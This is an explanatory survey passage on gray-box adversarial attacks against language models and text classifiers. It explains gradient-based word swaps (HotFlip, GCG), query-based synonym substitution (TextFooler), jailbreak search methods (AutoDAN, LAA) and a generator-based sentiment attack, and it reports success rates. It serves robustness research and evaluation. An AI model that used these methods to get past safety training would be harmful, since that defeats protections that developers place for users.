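# Gray-box adversarial attacks on language models, with an account of SGADV and AtkSE

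## How do adversarial attacks on language models work?

A gray-box adversarial attack on a language model is a deliberate attempt to make the model fail by someone who knows only part of the system. The attacker may know the model's architecture but not its weights, which are the numbers set during training. Or the attacker may see the probabilities behind each answer but no other internal information. Research on these attacks draws on two better-studied cases, in which the attacker either has full access to the model or can only send it text and read the reply.

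SGADV and AtkSE are gray-box attacks on other kinds of models, and the papers that introduced them do not test language models. SGADV, from *Similarity-based Gray-box Adversarial Attack Against Deep Face Recognition* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), is designed to fool face recognition systems when the attacker cannot see their database of enrolled faces. AtkSE, from *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022), is designed to mislead graph neural networks when the attacker knows the training labels. These networks make predictions about linked data such as social networks.

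### Basic terms

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes probabilities from them. Some models use those probabilities to generate text one token at a time. Others use them to sort texts into classes, such as positive and negative film reviews. Much of the early work on attacks targeted such classifiers.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, to make a model get it wrong. Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues (2023), in *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks*, trace the idea to two groups that discovered it independently in 2013. They give the example of a stop sign altered so that an image classifier labels it a speed limit sign. The amount of change is limited, because anyone could get a different label by submitting a different picture. Attacks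 on chat models often aim to produce content that developers trained the model to refuse, rather than a wrong label. An input that does this is called a jailbreak, and the methods used to search for jailbreaks overlap with those used to cause wrong labels.

The model under attack is called the victim model. An evasion attack changes the input to a trained victim, while a poisoning attack changes the data the developer trains it on. This distinction is one of the main divisions in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). SGADV is an evasion attack and AtkSE is a poisoning attack. The attacks on text in the rest of this section are all evasion attacks.

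A threat model lists what the attacker knows, can do and wants. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including its weights and gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. In a gray-box attack, the attacker knows part of the target system, and which part differs from paper to paper. Few outsiders get white-box access to a commercial model, but white-box attacks are still worth studying because, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, they test a system against the worst case.

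An attacker without access to the victim can train or download another model, called a surrogate model, and develop the attack on that. The attacker then tries the result on the victim. If the attack also succeeds there, it is said to transfer.

Attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, and studies compute it in different ways. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, divide the drop in the victim model's accuracy by its original accuracy, so texts the model already misclassified do not count. An attack that cuts accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% therefore has a success rate of 86.6%. For jailbreaks, the judge of whether each reply counts as a success may be a person, another model or a simple search for certain words. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison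 requires valid measurement*, point out that studies also differ in how they count repeated tries. An attacker who samples many replies to each request and keeps the best one will usually report a higher rate than one who samples once with the same method. Rates from different papers are therefore a poor basis for ranking attacks, and comparisons within one paper are safer.

### Why words are harder to attack than pixels

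An image reaches a model as a grid of numbers, and an attacker can change each number a little. NIST (2025) lists this continuity as an advantage of image data, because gradient methods then apply directly. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's output is, and the gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as each part of the input changes. The simplest image attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

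altered image = original image + ε × sign(gradient)

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this in smaller steps and, after each one, clips the result so that no pixel differs from its original value by more than ε. For example, a pixel's value might change from 0.50 to 0.51. Nobody looking at the picture would notice, but thousands of these small changes all move the loss in the same direction.

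Text can't be changed in such small steps. A model turns each token into an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents it, and the loss has a gradient with respect to that vector. Suppose the embedding of "good" is (0.80, 0.20). The method used on pixels might move it to (0.81, 0.19), but no word in the vocabulary has that vector. The attacker can only keep "good" or swap it for another word, whose vector may be far away.

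An attacker who runs the model on their own machine can feed the altered vectors directly into it instead of entering text. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, ran embedding-level attacks on requests from HarmBench, a benchmark for testing whether models resist jailbreaks. Against the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, one FGSM step succeeded on 24.5% of the requests and ten PGD steps on 72.1%. The methods used on pixels therefore also work on language models when the attacker can treat the input as continuous, but an attacker who can only enter text can't use them directly.

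An attacker who can only type text has to search through combinations of tokens. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, a 20-token sentence has about 600,000 possible single swaps and about 170 billion possible pairs of swaps. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) attribute the poor record of earlier automatic attacks to the fact that tokens are discrete. Some designers of those attacks had reported that they could not get reliable results at all.

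In *TEXTGRAD*, Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022) raise a second difficulty alongside the first, which is that the altered text should still read fluently. It should usually keep its meaning too. Unlike a changed pixel, a changed word is visible to any reader, and changing "good" to "bad" in a film review proves nothing, because the correct label changes too.

### With full access: estimating the effect of a swap

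Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a way to use the gradient without leaving the vocabulary. The gradient at the current word gives the slope of the loss in every direction of the embedding space. If that slope stayed constant all the way from the old word's vector to the new word's vector, the swap would change the loss by exactly

(new embedding − old embedding) · gradient

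where the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The attacker computes the gradient once and can then score every word in the vocabulary with cheap arithmetic.

HotFlip's own notation is different but equivalent. It represents a token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at the token's place and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying this vector by the embedding table gives the same result as looking up the token's embedding, as *ADAPT* (2026), a paper on finding text that activates chosen features inside a model, explains. Unlike the lookup, the multiplication has a gradient. Each entry of that gradient is the dot product of one token's embedding and the embedding gradient, so subtracting the old token's entry from the new token's, as HotFlip does, gives the formula above. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) use the embedding form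 in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. They note that scoring the entire vocabulary this way took less computation than running any of their models once.

In an example with invented numbers, a classifier assigns the label "positive" a probability of 0.74 for the text "an enjoyable film", which corresponds to a loss of 0.30 (the negative natural logarithm of 0.74). The embedding of "enjoyable" is (0.8, 0.2), and the gradient of the loss at that point is (−0.5, 1.0). The attacker wants to raise the loss by replacing "enjoyable" with one of three candidate words.

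| Candidate | Embedding | New minus old | Predicted change in loss | Loss when tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| watchable | (0.2, 0.4) | (−0.6, 0.2) | 0.30 + 0.20 = +0.50 | 0.45 |
| pleasant | (0.7, 0.5) | (−0.1, 0.3) | 0.05 + 0.30 = +0.35 | 0.90 |
| delightful | (1.0, 0.1) | (0.2, −0.1) | −0.10 − 0.10 = −0.20 | not tested |

The estimate ranks "watchable" first and rules out "delightful". The attacker then runs the two promising sentences through the model. "Watchable" raises the loss only from 0.30 to 0.45, while "pleasant" raises it to 0.90. A loss of 0.90 means a probability of 0.41 for "positive", which is low enough to flip the prediction because there are only two labels.

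The ranking was wrong because the slope changes between one word and the next. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling (2024)* calls the gradient "by no means an accurate estimation" of the loss after a swap, and gives this gap between smooth slopes and discrete choices as the reason for checking the estimates. HotFlip relied on the estimates and recomputed the gradient after each change. Wallace and colleagues added a check by scoring the best few candidates for each position with the model's actual loss.

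Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), Zou and colleagues' method, applies the same two stages to large chat models. Here the attacker wants to lower the loss on a particular output. In each round, GCG uses the gradient to shortlist the replacements with the most negative predicted change in loss for every position the attacker may edit. It then picks a random sample from all the shortlists together, runs each sampled text through the model, and keeps the one with the lowest measured loss. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, fixed one position in advance and tested replacements only there. Zou and colleagues found that considering all the positions worked much better for the same number of tests.

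How useful the estimate is to an attacker depends heavily on which swaps are allowed. Ebrahimi and colleagues worked mainly with single-character changes, on a classifier that sorts news stories into four topics. When HotFlip could alter up to 10% of the characters, it made the classifier give a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence on more than nine stories in ten. In one case, changing the last letter of "mood" switched the classifier's label for a story about Soweto's centenary from world news to science and technology. The changes had little effect on human readers, whose median accuracy fell from 87.49% on clean stories to 85.71% on altered ones.

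The same researchers found it harder to attack by replacing whole words. To preserve meaning, they required a replacement to have a very similar embedding and the same part of speech, and they left common function words alone. With one or two swaps per sentence, they could make only 41 adversarial examples, or 2% of the film-review sentences that the classifier had got right. Full access to the weights did not help much when so few replacements were allowed.

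### With queries only: ranking words by deletion

An attacker without gradients can still find out which words matter by removing them one at a time and seeing how the model's confidence score changes. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) built the TextFooler attack on this idea in *Is BERT Really Robust?*. The attacker doesn't know the model's architecture, weights or training data, but can send it any text and get back a label and a confidence score. Jin, Jin and colleagues call this black-box access, but others call it gray-box, as Belde and colleagues mention, because a score reveals more than a label alone.

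Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the classifier labels "a warm and funny film" as "positive" with a score of 0.94. The score drops by 0.32 to 0.62 without "funny", by 0.13 to 0.81 without "warm", and by 0.01 to 0.93 without "film", so the attacker starts with "funny". If deleting a word changes the label, TextFooler adds the rise in the wrong label's score to the drop, which moves that word up the ranking. Testing "a" and "and" takes two more queries, but TextFooler then removes such function words from the list to keep the sentence grammatical.

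The attacker then tries synonyms. "Humorous" gives a score of 0.80, "amusing" 0.71 and "comical" 0.58. None of them flips the label, so the attacker keeps "comical", which lowered the score most, and moves on to "warm". "Cosy" now gives 0.52 and "tender" 0.44. The classifier therefore labels "a tender and comical film" negative, although a person would still read it as praise. The attack takes eleven queries in total.

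TextFooler checks candidate synonyms before using them. It considers at most 50 neighbors of a word, taken from embeddings that other researchers had tuned for finding synonyms, and discards those with a different part of speech. A separate model then compares the whole altered sentence with the previous version and rejects it if the two differ too much in meaning. If several candidates flip the label, TextFooler uses the one closest in meaning to the original. In one actual case, a complaint about characters "cast in impossibly contrived situations", TextFooler changed the classifier's label by replacing "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully".

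TextFooler worked well even though the attacker knew little about the model. On short film reviews, it cut the accuracy of BERT, then a leading language model, from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing 16.7% of the words, with an average of 166 queries per review. Most of this drop depended on the ranking. When Jin and colleagues picked words at random instead and kept everything else the same, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

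These figures look far better than HotFlip's 2%, even though TextFooler's attacker has less access, but much of the gap probably reflects TextFooler's looser rules. HotFlip's word-level test allowed only one or two swaps and required a cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two embeddings point the same way) above 0.8. TextFooler could make as many swaps as it needed and accepted 0.7, in a different embedding space. The two tests also used different models, so the comparison doesn't show that gradients are useless.

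Under looser rules, an altered text may no longer mean what the original did. Jin and colleagues asked human judges about 100 altered film reviews, and the judges' labels for the original and altered versions agreed 92% of the time. Agreement was 85% for sentence pairs in a logic task, so a fair number of the attack's apparent successes there may be texts whose correct answer had changed. Some altered texts were also bad English. In one, "shows the ransom money" became "testify the ransom money". Hou and colleagues say that query-based attacks in general often produce ambiguous or invalid sentences.

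The altered texts also transferred poorly to other models. When Jin and colleagues gave BERT long film reviews that had fooled a convolutional network, its accuracy was 90.2%, compared with 90.9% on unaltered reviews. Transfer was better in the logic task, where the second model's accuracy fell from the eighties to between 49.4% and 67.7%. An attacker using a surrogate in place of queries would have done badly on the reviews and moderately well on the logic task's sentence pairs.

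The method's main drawback is the number of queries it needs. Ranking by deletion takes one query per word before the first replacement, or more than 200 for a typical long film review. Belde and colleagues tried to reduce this number by first removing whole sentences or segments, then looking for single words inside the most influential one. Against DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, this cut the average from 425 queries to 362 with almost no loss of success. Against a classifier built on Llama 3, a much larger and newer model, their best variant only cut the number from 430 to 415. Plain deletion already had a 98% success rate on that model, and the larger model was no safer than the small one.

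Hou and colleagues compared gradient-based attacks with query-based attacks, which don't use gradients, on a BERT classifier of film-review sentences. Their own white-box method, TextGrad, represents the choice of positions and replacements as continuous weights, improves those weights using gradients, and then samples words from them. It succeeded on 93.5% of attempts, compared with 82.8% for TextFooler and 86.6% for the best of four query-based attacks. An earlier gradient-based method, GBDA, succeeded on 85.7%, a lower rate than three of the four query-based attacks.

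## What do researchers mean by gray-box?

TextFooler is one of many attacks that some researchers call black-box and others call gray-box (or grey-box, in the British spelling). Two papers can use "gray-box" for attackers who have no information in common.

### Which part the attacker knows

Architecture is the usual example of what a gray-box attacker knows. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, says a gray-box attacker may know a model's architecture but not its parameter values (weights). SC Magazine's *4 key takeaways from NIST's new guide on AI cyber threats* gives the same example. Other definitions are looser. Alsmadi (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Text Analysis and Generation*, mentions the type of features or training data a model uses. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language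 Models* (2026), which deals with models that act through tools, adds training methods, logs and documentation.

In both *CacheTrap* (2025) and *Invisible Hands* (2025), the attacker tampers with a running model's memory while knowing only its architecture. The attacker has no copy of the victim's weights, so they study a public model of the same design to look for the bits that would do the most damage if flipped. The CacheTrap attacker flips bits in the key-value cache, where a model stores intermediate results for the text it has read so far. The Invisible Hands attacker flips bits in the weights without being able to read them. The term gray-box describes only what these attackers know. They can also change the victim's memory, which an ordinary chatbot user cannot do.

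Other researchers use "gray-box" to mean access to output scores. These may be logits, the model's raw scores for each possible output, or log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities computed from the logits. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) describes an attacker who sees only the victim's API (the interface through which programs send it requests) and the logits it returns, and who uses them to train a local copy. A comment in the paper's sample code calls the same victim a "black-box teacher". In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) also call an attack that reads log-probabilities gray-box.

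*Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser definition, in which a gray-box attacker has no direct access to the parameters but can observe the model's responses or behavior. Anyone who uses a chatbot can observe its responses, so this definition alone hardly separates gray-box from black-box.

Some gray-box attackers know the model completely. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Score-Based Optimization*, Zhang, Luo and Zhang (2023) work on image classifiers. Their attacker usually has full access to the classifier but does not know the pre-processor, a defense that cleans up each image before it reaches the classifier. In SGADV, the hidden part is the database of enrolled faces. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) covers models that take in both images and text. Developers often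 build these models from a mix of open-source and private parts, so an attacker may have the part that processes images but know little about the language model behind it.

A gray-box attacker may instead know how the model was trained. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) consider a model fine-tuned (trained further) on private medical conversations. The attacker knows how the owner fine-tuned the model and wants to learn a statistic about the conversations, such as the share of patients who are women. In *Blindfolded Attackers Still Threatening*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2022) describe gray-box attacks on graphs, where the attacker has training labels and limited knowledge of the model's structure. AtkSE is also a gray-box attack on graphs.

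| Paper | Known | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| *CacheTrap* | Architecture | Weights and training data |
| *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* | Logits | Weights and everything else behind the API |
| Park and colleagues | Log-probabilities of tokens | Gradients |
| Li and colleagues | Responses or behavior | Parameters |
| Zhang and colleagues | The whole classifier | The defense in front of it |
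| *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* | One component, such as the image encoder, or the distribution of the training data | The full language model, its alignment layers or its deployment settings |
| Huang and colleagues | Starting model, fine-tuning method, instruction template, dataset size, and a similar dataset | Fine-tuned weights and the private dataset |
| Xu and colleagues | Training labels and some of the model's structure | Parameters and replies to queries |

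Some of these attackers have nearly opposite access. The one who copies a model through its API can only query it, which the one who attacks a graph model can't do. Xu and colleagues compare five levels of access to graph models. In their scheme, a black-box attacker can query the victim but has no labels, while a gray-box attacker has labels but can't make queries. Gray-box access therefore doesn't always fall between black-box and white-box access, although the name suggests that it does.

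### One attack, several labels

Researchers mostly agree on which attacks are clearly white-box or clearly black-box. GCG needs the victim's gradients, and Maloyan, Li and colleagues, and Yi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models*, all treat it as white-box. In PAIR, one language model writes and revises jailbreak prompts for another. Both Park and colleagues and Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, classify it as black-box. Researchers disagree about how to label attacks that depend on the victim's output scores.

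AutoDAN, one of these, improves jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines its best candidates. Li and colleagues call it a typical gray-box attack because it chooses among candidates using the model's probabilities. Park and colleagues call it white-box, although their description of it mentions no gradients. Chu and colleagues mark it as unsuitable for black-box access and report no results for it on the four models that they could only query. The labels probably differ because AutoDAN needs only the model's probabilities, which suggests gray-box, but an attacker usually gets them by running the model on their own machine, where everything else is visible too. Yi and colleagues list a different method, also named AutoDAN, among gradient-based attacks.

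Researchers have labeled the LAA attack gray-box, black-box and white-box. The attack changes a few tokens at random and keeps the change if the log-probability of a target word rises. Park and colleagues classify it as gray-box because it reads log-probabilities but needs no gradients. Chu and colleagues mark it as possible with black-box access, and they cite its 100% success rate on the DeepSeek-V3 model as evidence of risk in "real-world black-box settings". They sort attacks mainly by how they produce their prompts, and only secondarily by access. Yi and colleagues put the work that introduced LAA among gradient-based white-box attacks, even though they describe its method as random search. They seem to have grouped it with GCG because both attacks add an optimized string of tokens to a request.

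Yi and colleagues' survey has only two categories, white-box and black-box, so attackers with partial access have to go into one or the other. It classifies attacks that use logits as white-box, while acknowledging that the attacker may not have all the information the term implies. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) classifies attackers who see logits as black-box. It separates "Blackbox (with logits)" from "Blackbox (generation only)", where the attacker sees just the final text or label. These names are clumsy, but they make clear what the attacker sees.

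Researchers similarly disagree about how to classify attacks that use a surrogate. Feng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of White Box and Gray Box Adversarial Attacks*, classify transfer from a surrogate as a gray-box attack, but two of the works they cite as gray-box examples have "black-box" in their titles. Li and colleagues build their own attack on a surrogate and call it black-box because the method takes no information from the victim. But both of their surrogates are also among their five victims. When the surrogate and the victim are the same model, the attacker has the victim's internal activations, which amounts to white-box access. Zhang and colleagues concede that their gray-box setting could equally count as a black-box transfer attack, with the bare classifier as the surrogate and the defended system as the victim.

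### A checklist of access

One remedy is to list what the attacker has. Seven items cover most of the cases above: architecture, weights, gradients, output scores, training data, surrounding components and query budget. Xu and colleagues do something similar for attacks on graphs, which they sort by access to parameters, labels, queries and model structure, with a separate mark for limited access. Maloyan treats the number of queries, computing power and time separately from the attacker's level of knowledge.

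Surrounding components are easy to leave out, but they can change a result a lot. Zhang and colleagues tested their image defense on a standard set of small photographs. The defended classifier kept 92.3% accuracy when the attacker worked only on the undefended classifier, and 67.7% when the attacker could take the defense into account. For language models, one such component is the system prompt, the instructions an operator gives a model before any user writes to it. Park and colleagues built LAA prompts against Llama-2-7B in its default state, where they succeeded on 2% of requests. The same prompts succeeded on 58% when a system prompt that nobody had designed to affect safety gave the model a conscientious personality.

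The checklist should record what an attack uses, which may be less than what the researchers had access to. Park and colleagues ran LAA on seven models whose weights anyone can download, but LAA does not need them. Here is the checklist for LAA and for Huang and colleagues' attack on private medical data.

| Item | LAA | Inferring a statistic about private training data |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Not needed | Known |
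| Weights | Not needed | Known for the starting model, hidden for the fine-tuned one |
| Gradients | Not needed | None from the victim, but available on copies the attacker trains |
| Output scores | Log-probabilities of tokens | Not used; the attacker reads only the generated text |
| Training data | Not needed | Hidden, but the attacker knows its size and has similar data |
| Surrounding components | Default settings while building the attack, in Park and colleagues' tests | Instruction template known |
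| Query budget | Every trial change costs a query, so the study should state a limit | No limit in the threat model |

Both attacks are labeled gray-box, but they call for different defenses. If a company stopped returning log-probabilities, LAA would lose the information it relies on, but this would not affect the attacker seeking the medical statistic. To hinder that attacker, the company could keep the starting model and fine-tuning method secret, which would not affect LAA.

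Three details don't fit neatly into seven rows and take a sentence each to describe. The first is when the attacker has access to the victim. An attacker might have access while training a program that rewrites texts and lose it before using the program, so "no queries" would be true only of the finished attack. The second is what the attacker can alter, because a list of knowledge alone would make the bit-flipping attackers look fairly weak. The third is how the surrogate relates to the victim, because a model from the same family is likely to be more useful than an unrelated one.

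### Is the word worth keeping?

The main argument for studying gray-box attacks is that real attackers usually have partial knowledge of their target, and a study that considered only full access or none would miss them. Feng and colleagues make this case for language systems, where an attacker may have learned something from public documentation without having the model itself. According to the bit-flipping papers, developers often publish architectures but guard weights that may have cost millions of dollars to train. *AESOP* (2026), which presents an attack that overloads chains of models with extra work, adds that a system's response times can reveal its architecture even if nobody publishes it.

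The argument is sound, but it supports studying partial knowledge in general and does not make every gray-box assumption realistic. The AESOP attacker also uses gradients from a surrogate model in the victim's family. Against a custom architecture, the attacker lacks a good surrogate and must probe the system instead, which makes the attack slower and noisier. It is therefore fair to assume that the attacker knows the architecture when a company runs a fine-tuned copy of an open model, but less so when a developer uses an unpublished design.

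Huang and colleagues make a stronger assumption, that the attacker has a second dataset that differs from the private one only in how common the target property is. For the test on patients' gender, they split 29,791 labeled conversations from one source, using 15,000 to train the victim model and leaving the other 14,791 for the attacker. An outsider would seldom have data that so closely matches a hospital's private records.

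Xu and colleagues raise a similar objection to the usual gray-box assumptions about graphs. Labels are expensive to collect, and most real networks have none. They give the example of a bank's internal credit-risk model. Customers who want a better score cannot query the model, do not know its structure and have no labels.

The strongest objection to the term "gray-box" is that it makes results hard to compare, because papers apply it to different attacks. Chu and colleagues ran both AutoDAN and LAA on five open models, with the same 160 forbidden questions and the same judge. AutoDAN's success rate averaged 70% across those models, and LAA's averaged 85%. A reader who follows Li and colleagues in calling AutoDAN gray-box, and Chu and colleagues in calling LAA black-box, would report a gray-box success rate of 70%. A reader who follows Park and colleagues, who label AutoDAN white-box and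 LAA gray-box, would report 85% from the same data.

"Gray-box" is still useful as a loose label for work on attackers with partial knowledge, as long as each study also lists what its attacker had access to. It is best not to average results across all the studies that researchers have called gray-box.

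## How does a gray-box attack on a text classifier work?

*Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) uses "grey-box" to describe an attack in which the attacker has full access to the victim model for a while and then loses it. The attacker uses the weights and gradients of a classifier that sorts Yelp reviews into positive and negative to train a second model, the generator. After training, the generator rewrites new reviews so that the classifier mislabels them, and the attacker no longer needs to query the classifier or compute its gradients.

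The idea of a gray-box attack came from work on images. In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (2018), Xiao, Li and colleagues trained a network to make small changes to images. They called the setting "semi-whitebox" because the attacker needs the victim model only during training. Their network altered 1,000 images in under 0.01 seconds, while a method that optimized each image separately took more than three hours. A 2019 review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, calls the same arrangement "semi-white (gray) box". The method did not transfer directly to text because a text generator has to choose words, and gradients can't pass through that choice.

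### Passing gradients through a choice of words

Xu and colleagues' generator is an auto-encoder, a network that reproduces the sentence it is given. They first trained it to copy Yelp reviews, and its copies scored 97.7 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of how many words and short phrases two texts share. The attack training then trains it to make small changes that mislead the classifier. They also tried a generator trained to paraphrase, but it did poorly on Yelp reviews.

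To learn which changes help, the generator needs the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to the generator's word scores. Suppose the generator writes "great" because that word has the highest score. Raising the score of "good" has no effect until it exceeds the score of "great", when the chosen word switches to "good". The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the generator can't learn from it.

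Gumbel-softmax, which Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, introduced, replaces the jump with a steep slope. Each word gets a weight between 0 and 1:

weight of word i = exp((log pᵢ + gᵢ) / τ) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all words

Here pᵢ is the generator's probability for word i, gᵢ is random noise from the Gumbel distribution, and τ is a setting called the temperature. If the generator always picked the word with the highest log pᵢ + gᵢ, it would pick each word with probability pᵢ. Here is one draw with invented numbers and a vocabulary of three words.

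| Word | Probability | Noise | Log probability + noise | Weight at τ = 1 | Weight at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.49 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| good | 0.3 | 1.1 | −0.10 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| fine | 0.2 | 0.1 | −1.51 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

In this draw, "good" gets the most weight. At τ = 0.1, the classifier receives 0.98 times the embedding of "good" plus 0.02 times the embedding of "great", which is very close to the embedding of "good" alone. The weights still vary smoothly with the generator's probabilities, so the gradient can pass from the classifier back to the generator.

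The temperature involves a trade-off. At a high temperature, the classifier trains the generator on blends that don't correspond to any word. At a low temperature, the blends are close to real words, but the gradients vary much more from one random draw to the next, as Jang and colleagues explain. Xu and colleagues tried several values and found that 0.1 worked best. The trade-off is still a research topic, and *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) proposes estimators with less variance.

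### Three losses

During attack training, the generator minimizes a weighted sum of three losses:

total = λ₁ × [λ₂ × rebuilding + (1 − λ₂) × meaning] + (1 − λ₁) × fooling

The fooling loss is the logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label, so if that probability drops from 0.9 to 0.3, the loss falls from −0.11 to −1.20. The rebuilding loss is low when the generator gives the original sentence a high probability, which keeps the wording close to the original and the sentence coherent. The meaning loss compares the average word embeddings of the original and altered reviews and is meant to reward similarity.

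The fooling loss conflicts with the other two, so a higher λ₁ gives reviews that are more faithful to the originals but fool the classifier less often. With λ₁ = 0.8 and λ₂ = 0.5, for example, the rebuilding and meaning losses each have a weight of 0.4, and the fooling loss has a weight of 0.2.

The first version of the generator fooled the classifier in only one direction. The classifier's accuracy fell to 28.4% on negative reviews but stayed at 99.8% on positive ones. Xu and colleagues suspect that the generator had learned to add positive words to every review. They changed the fooling loss so that each training step concentrated on whichever class the attack was handling worse. This evened out the classifier's accuracy, to 72.3% on positive reviews and 78.8% on negative ones. But when two annotators read a small sample of the altered reviews, they found that only 12% still expressed the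 original sentiment, and they could not judge the sentiment of another 80%.

### Keeping the correct label

The last result matters because an attack that also changes the correct label doesn't show that the classifier made a mistake. Xu and colleagues give the example of changing "the movie is great" to "the movie is awful". They call keeping the original label "label preservation".

They made three changes to the generator, replacing the class-balancing step, which added little once these were in place.

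The generator tended to produce reviews that the classifier mislabeled with very high confidence, and the surest way to do that is to reverse the review's opinion. Xu and colleagues therefore used label smoothing, which lowers the generator's target probability. When it turns a negative prediction positive, for instance, the target is a positive probability of 0.6 instead of 1.0. With this change, the share of altered reviews that kept their sentiment rose to 46%.

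Ordinary word embeddings often place antonyms such as "cheap" and "pricey" close together, so swapping one for the other barely affects the meaning loss. Counter-fitting uses dictionaries of synonyms and antonyms to adjust the embeddings so that they reflect these relations better. With counter-fitted embeddings, the share rose to 64%.

Unlike TextFooler, which edits an existing sentence, an auto-encoder writes every word afresh and can garble words that did not need to change. Xu and colleagues therefore added a copy mechanism, so that the generator writes only the few words most important to the sentiment and copies the rest from the original. This raised the BLEU score from 79.9 to 85.7 and the share of reviews that kept their sentiment to 68%. Even with this best version, the annotators judged that 2% of reviews had changed sentiment and could not decide about the other 30%.

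The copy mechanism also weakens the claim that the attacker doesn't need the classifier after training. It identifies important words using the attention weights from one of the classifiers, which measure how much each word counts. The attacker apparently has to run that classifier on every new review, and so would need to keep a copy of it.

Later studies confirm that attacks often fail to preserve labels. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a benchmark for language models, used human checkers to filter the output of many attacks. They rejected more than 85% of the examples from most attacks, and every attack's success rate was below 11% after this filtering. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), human raters found that 7% of one attack's examples kept their original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. One likely cause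 was that the attack chose replacement words that fit the context, as antonyms often do.

Checking by hand is slow, so some researchers now use a language model instead. *LBA* (2026), for example, uses GPT-4o to judge altered texts. Others still rely on people. Three annotators checked 500 altered solutions for *EST-PRM* (2026), which tests models that grade mathematical reasoning.

### How well the attack worked

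Xu and colleagues used Yelp reviews of up to 50 tokens, half of them positive and half negative. They trained on 407,298 reviews and tested on 22,608. The victim models were an LSTM, which reads a text in order, and a convolutional network (CNN), which looks for short patterns. They used a third classifier, built on BERT, only to test whether the attacks transferred.

Since looser rules can raise an attack's success rate, Xu and colleagues tuned every attack to reduce the victim's accuracy to about the same level, then compared the quality of the altered reviews. They did this at three accuracy levels, the middle one being 70% to 80%. The comparison against the LSTM included TYC, an older white-box attack that replaces words one at a time, and used a similarity score that compares embeddings of the whole review.

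| Attack | LSTM accuracy | BLEU | Similarity | BERT accuracy | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | – | – | 97.0% | – |
| TYC | 75.3% | 41.2 | −7.6 | 78.2% | 1.2 |
| HotFlip | 75.3% | 80.0 | 38.1 | 91.7% | 0.3 |
| TextFooler | 73.6% | 88.5 | 84.1 | 92.8% | 1.0 |
| Generator | 77.1% | 83.5 | 74.6 | 92.6% | 0.03 |

The generator's clear advantage was speed. It was ten times as fast as HotFlip and about 33 times as fast as TextFooler. At these rates, altering all 22,608 test reviews would take the generator about 11 minutes and TextFooler more than six hours. These times exclude the generator's training, so the advantage matters mainly to someone who wants to alter a lot of text.

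TextFooler produced better reviews, which stayed closer to the original wording and meaning even though they fooled the LSTM slightly more often. But against the CNN, Xu and colleagues could not tune TextFooler to reach the middle level, while the generator reached all three levels.

The generator's reviews hardly transferred to BERT, whose accuracy fell only from 97.0% to 92.6%, so an attacker who trained on the wrong classifier would have gained little. TYC appears to transfer much better, but its output was largely gibberish. One of its altered reviews began "homeschoolers and tantrumming to marker with". Mislabeling such a text is not much of an error, because the text has no clear sentiment.

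Crowdworkers then judged 50 successful examples per method (HotFlip, TextFooler and the generator) at each of two accuracy levels. They rated TextFooler's reviews as the most natural and the closest to the originals, and HotFlip did worst overall. The generator did best on label preservation, which most of its extra parts were meant to improve. With so few examples, small differences between the methods are unreliable.

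The altered reviews varied in quality. In the phrase "these guys were all awesome", TextFooler replaced "awesome" with "magnificent", and the generator replaced it with "impresses". In another review, HotFlip changed "hard to deal with" to "ginko to deal with".

### Training a stronger classifier at the same time

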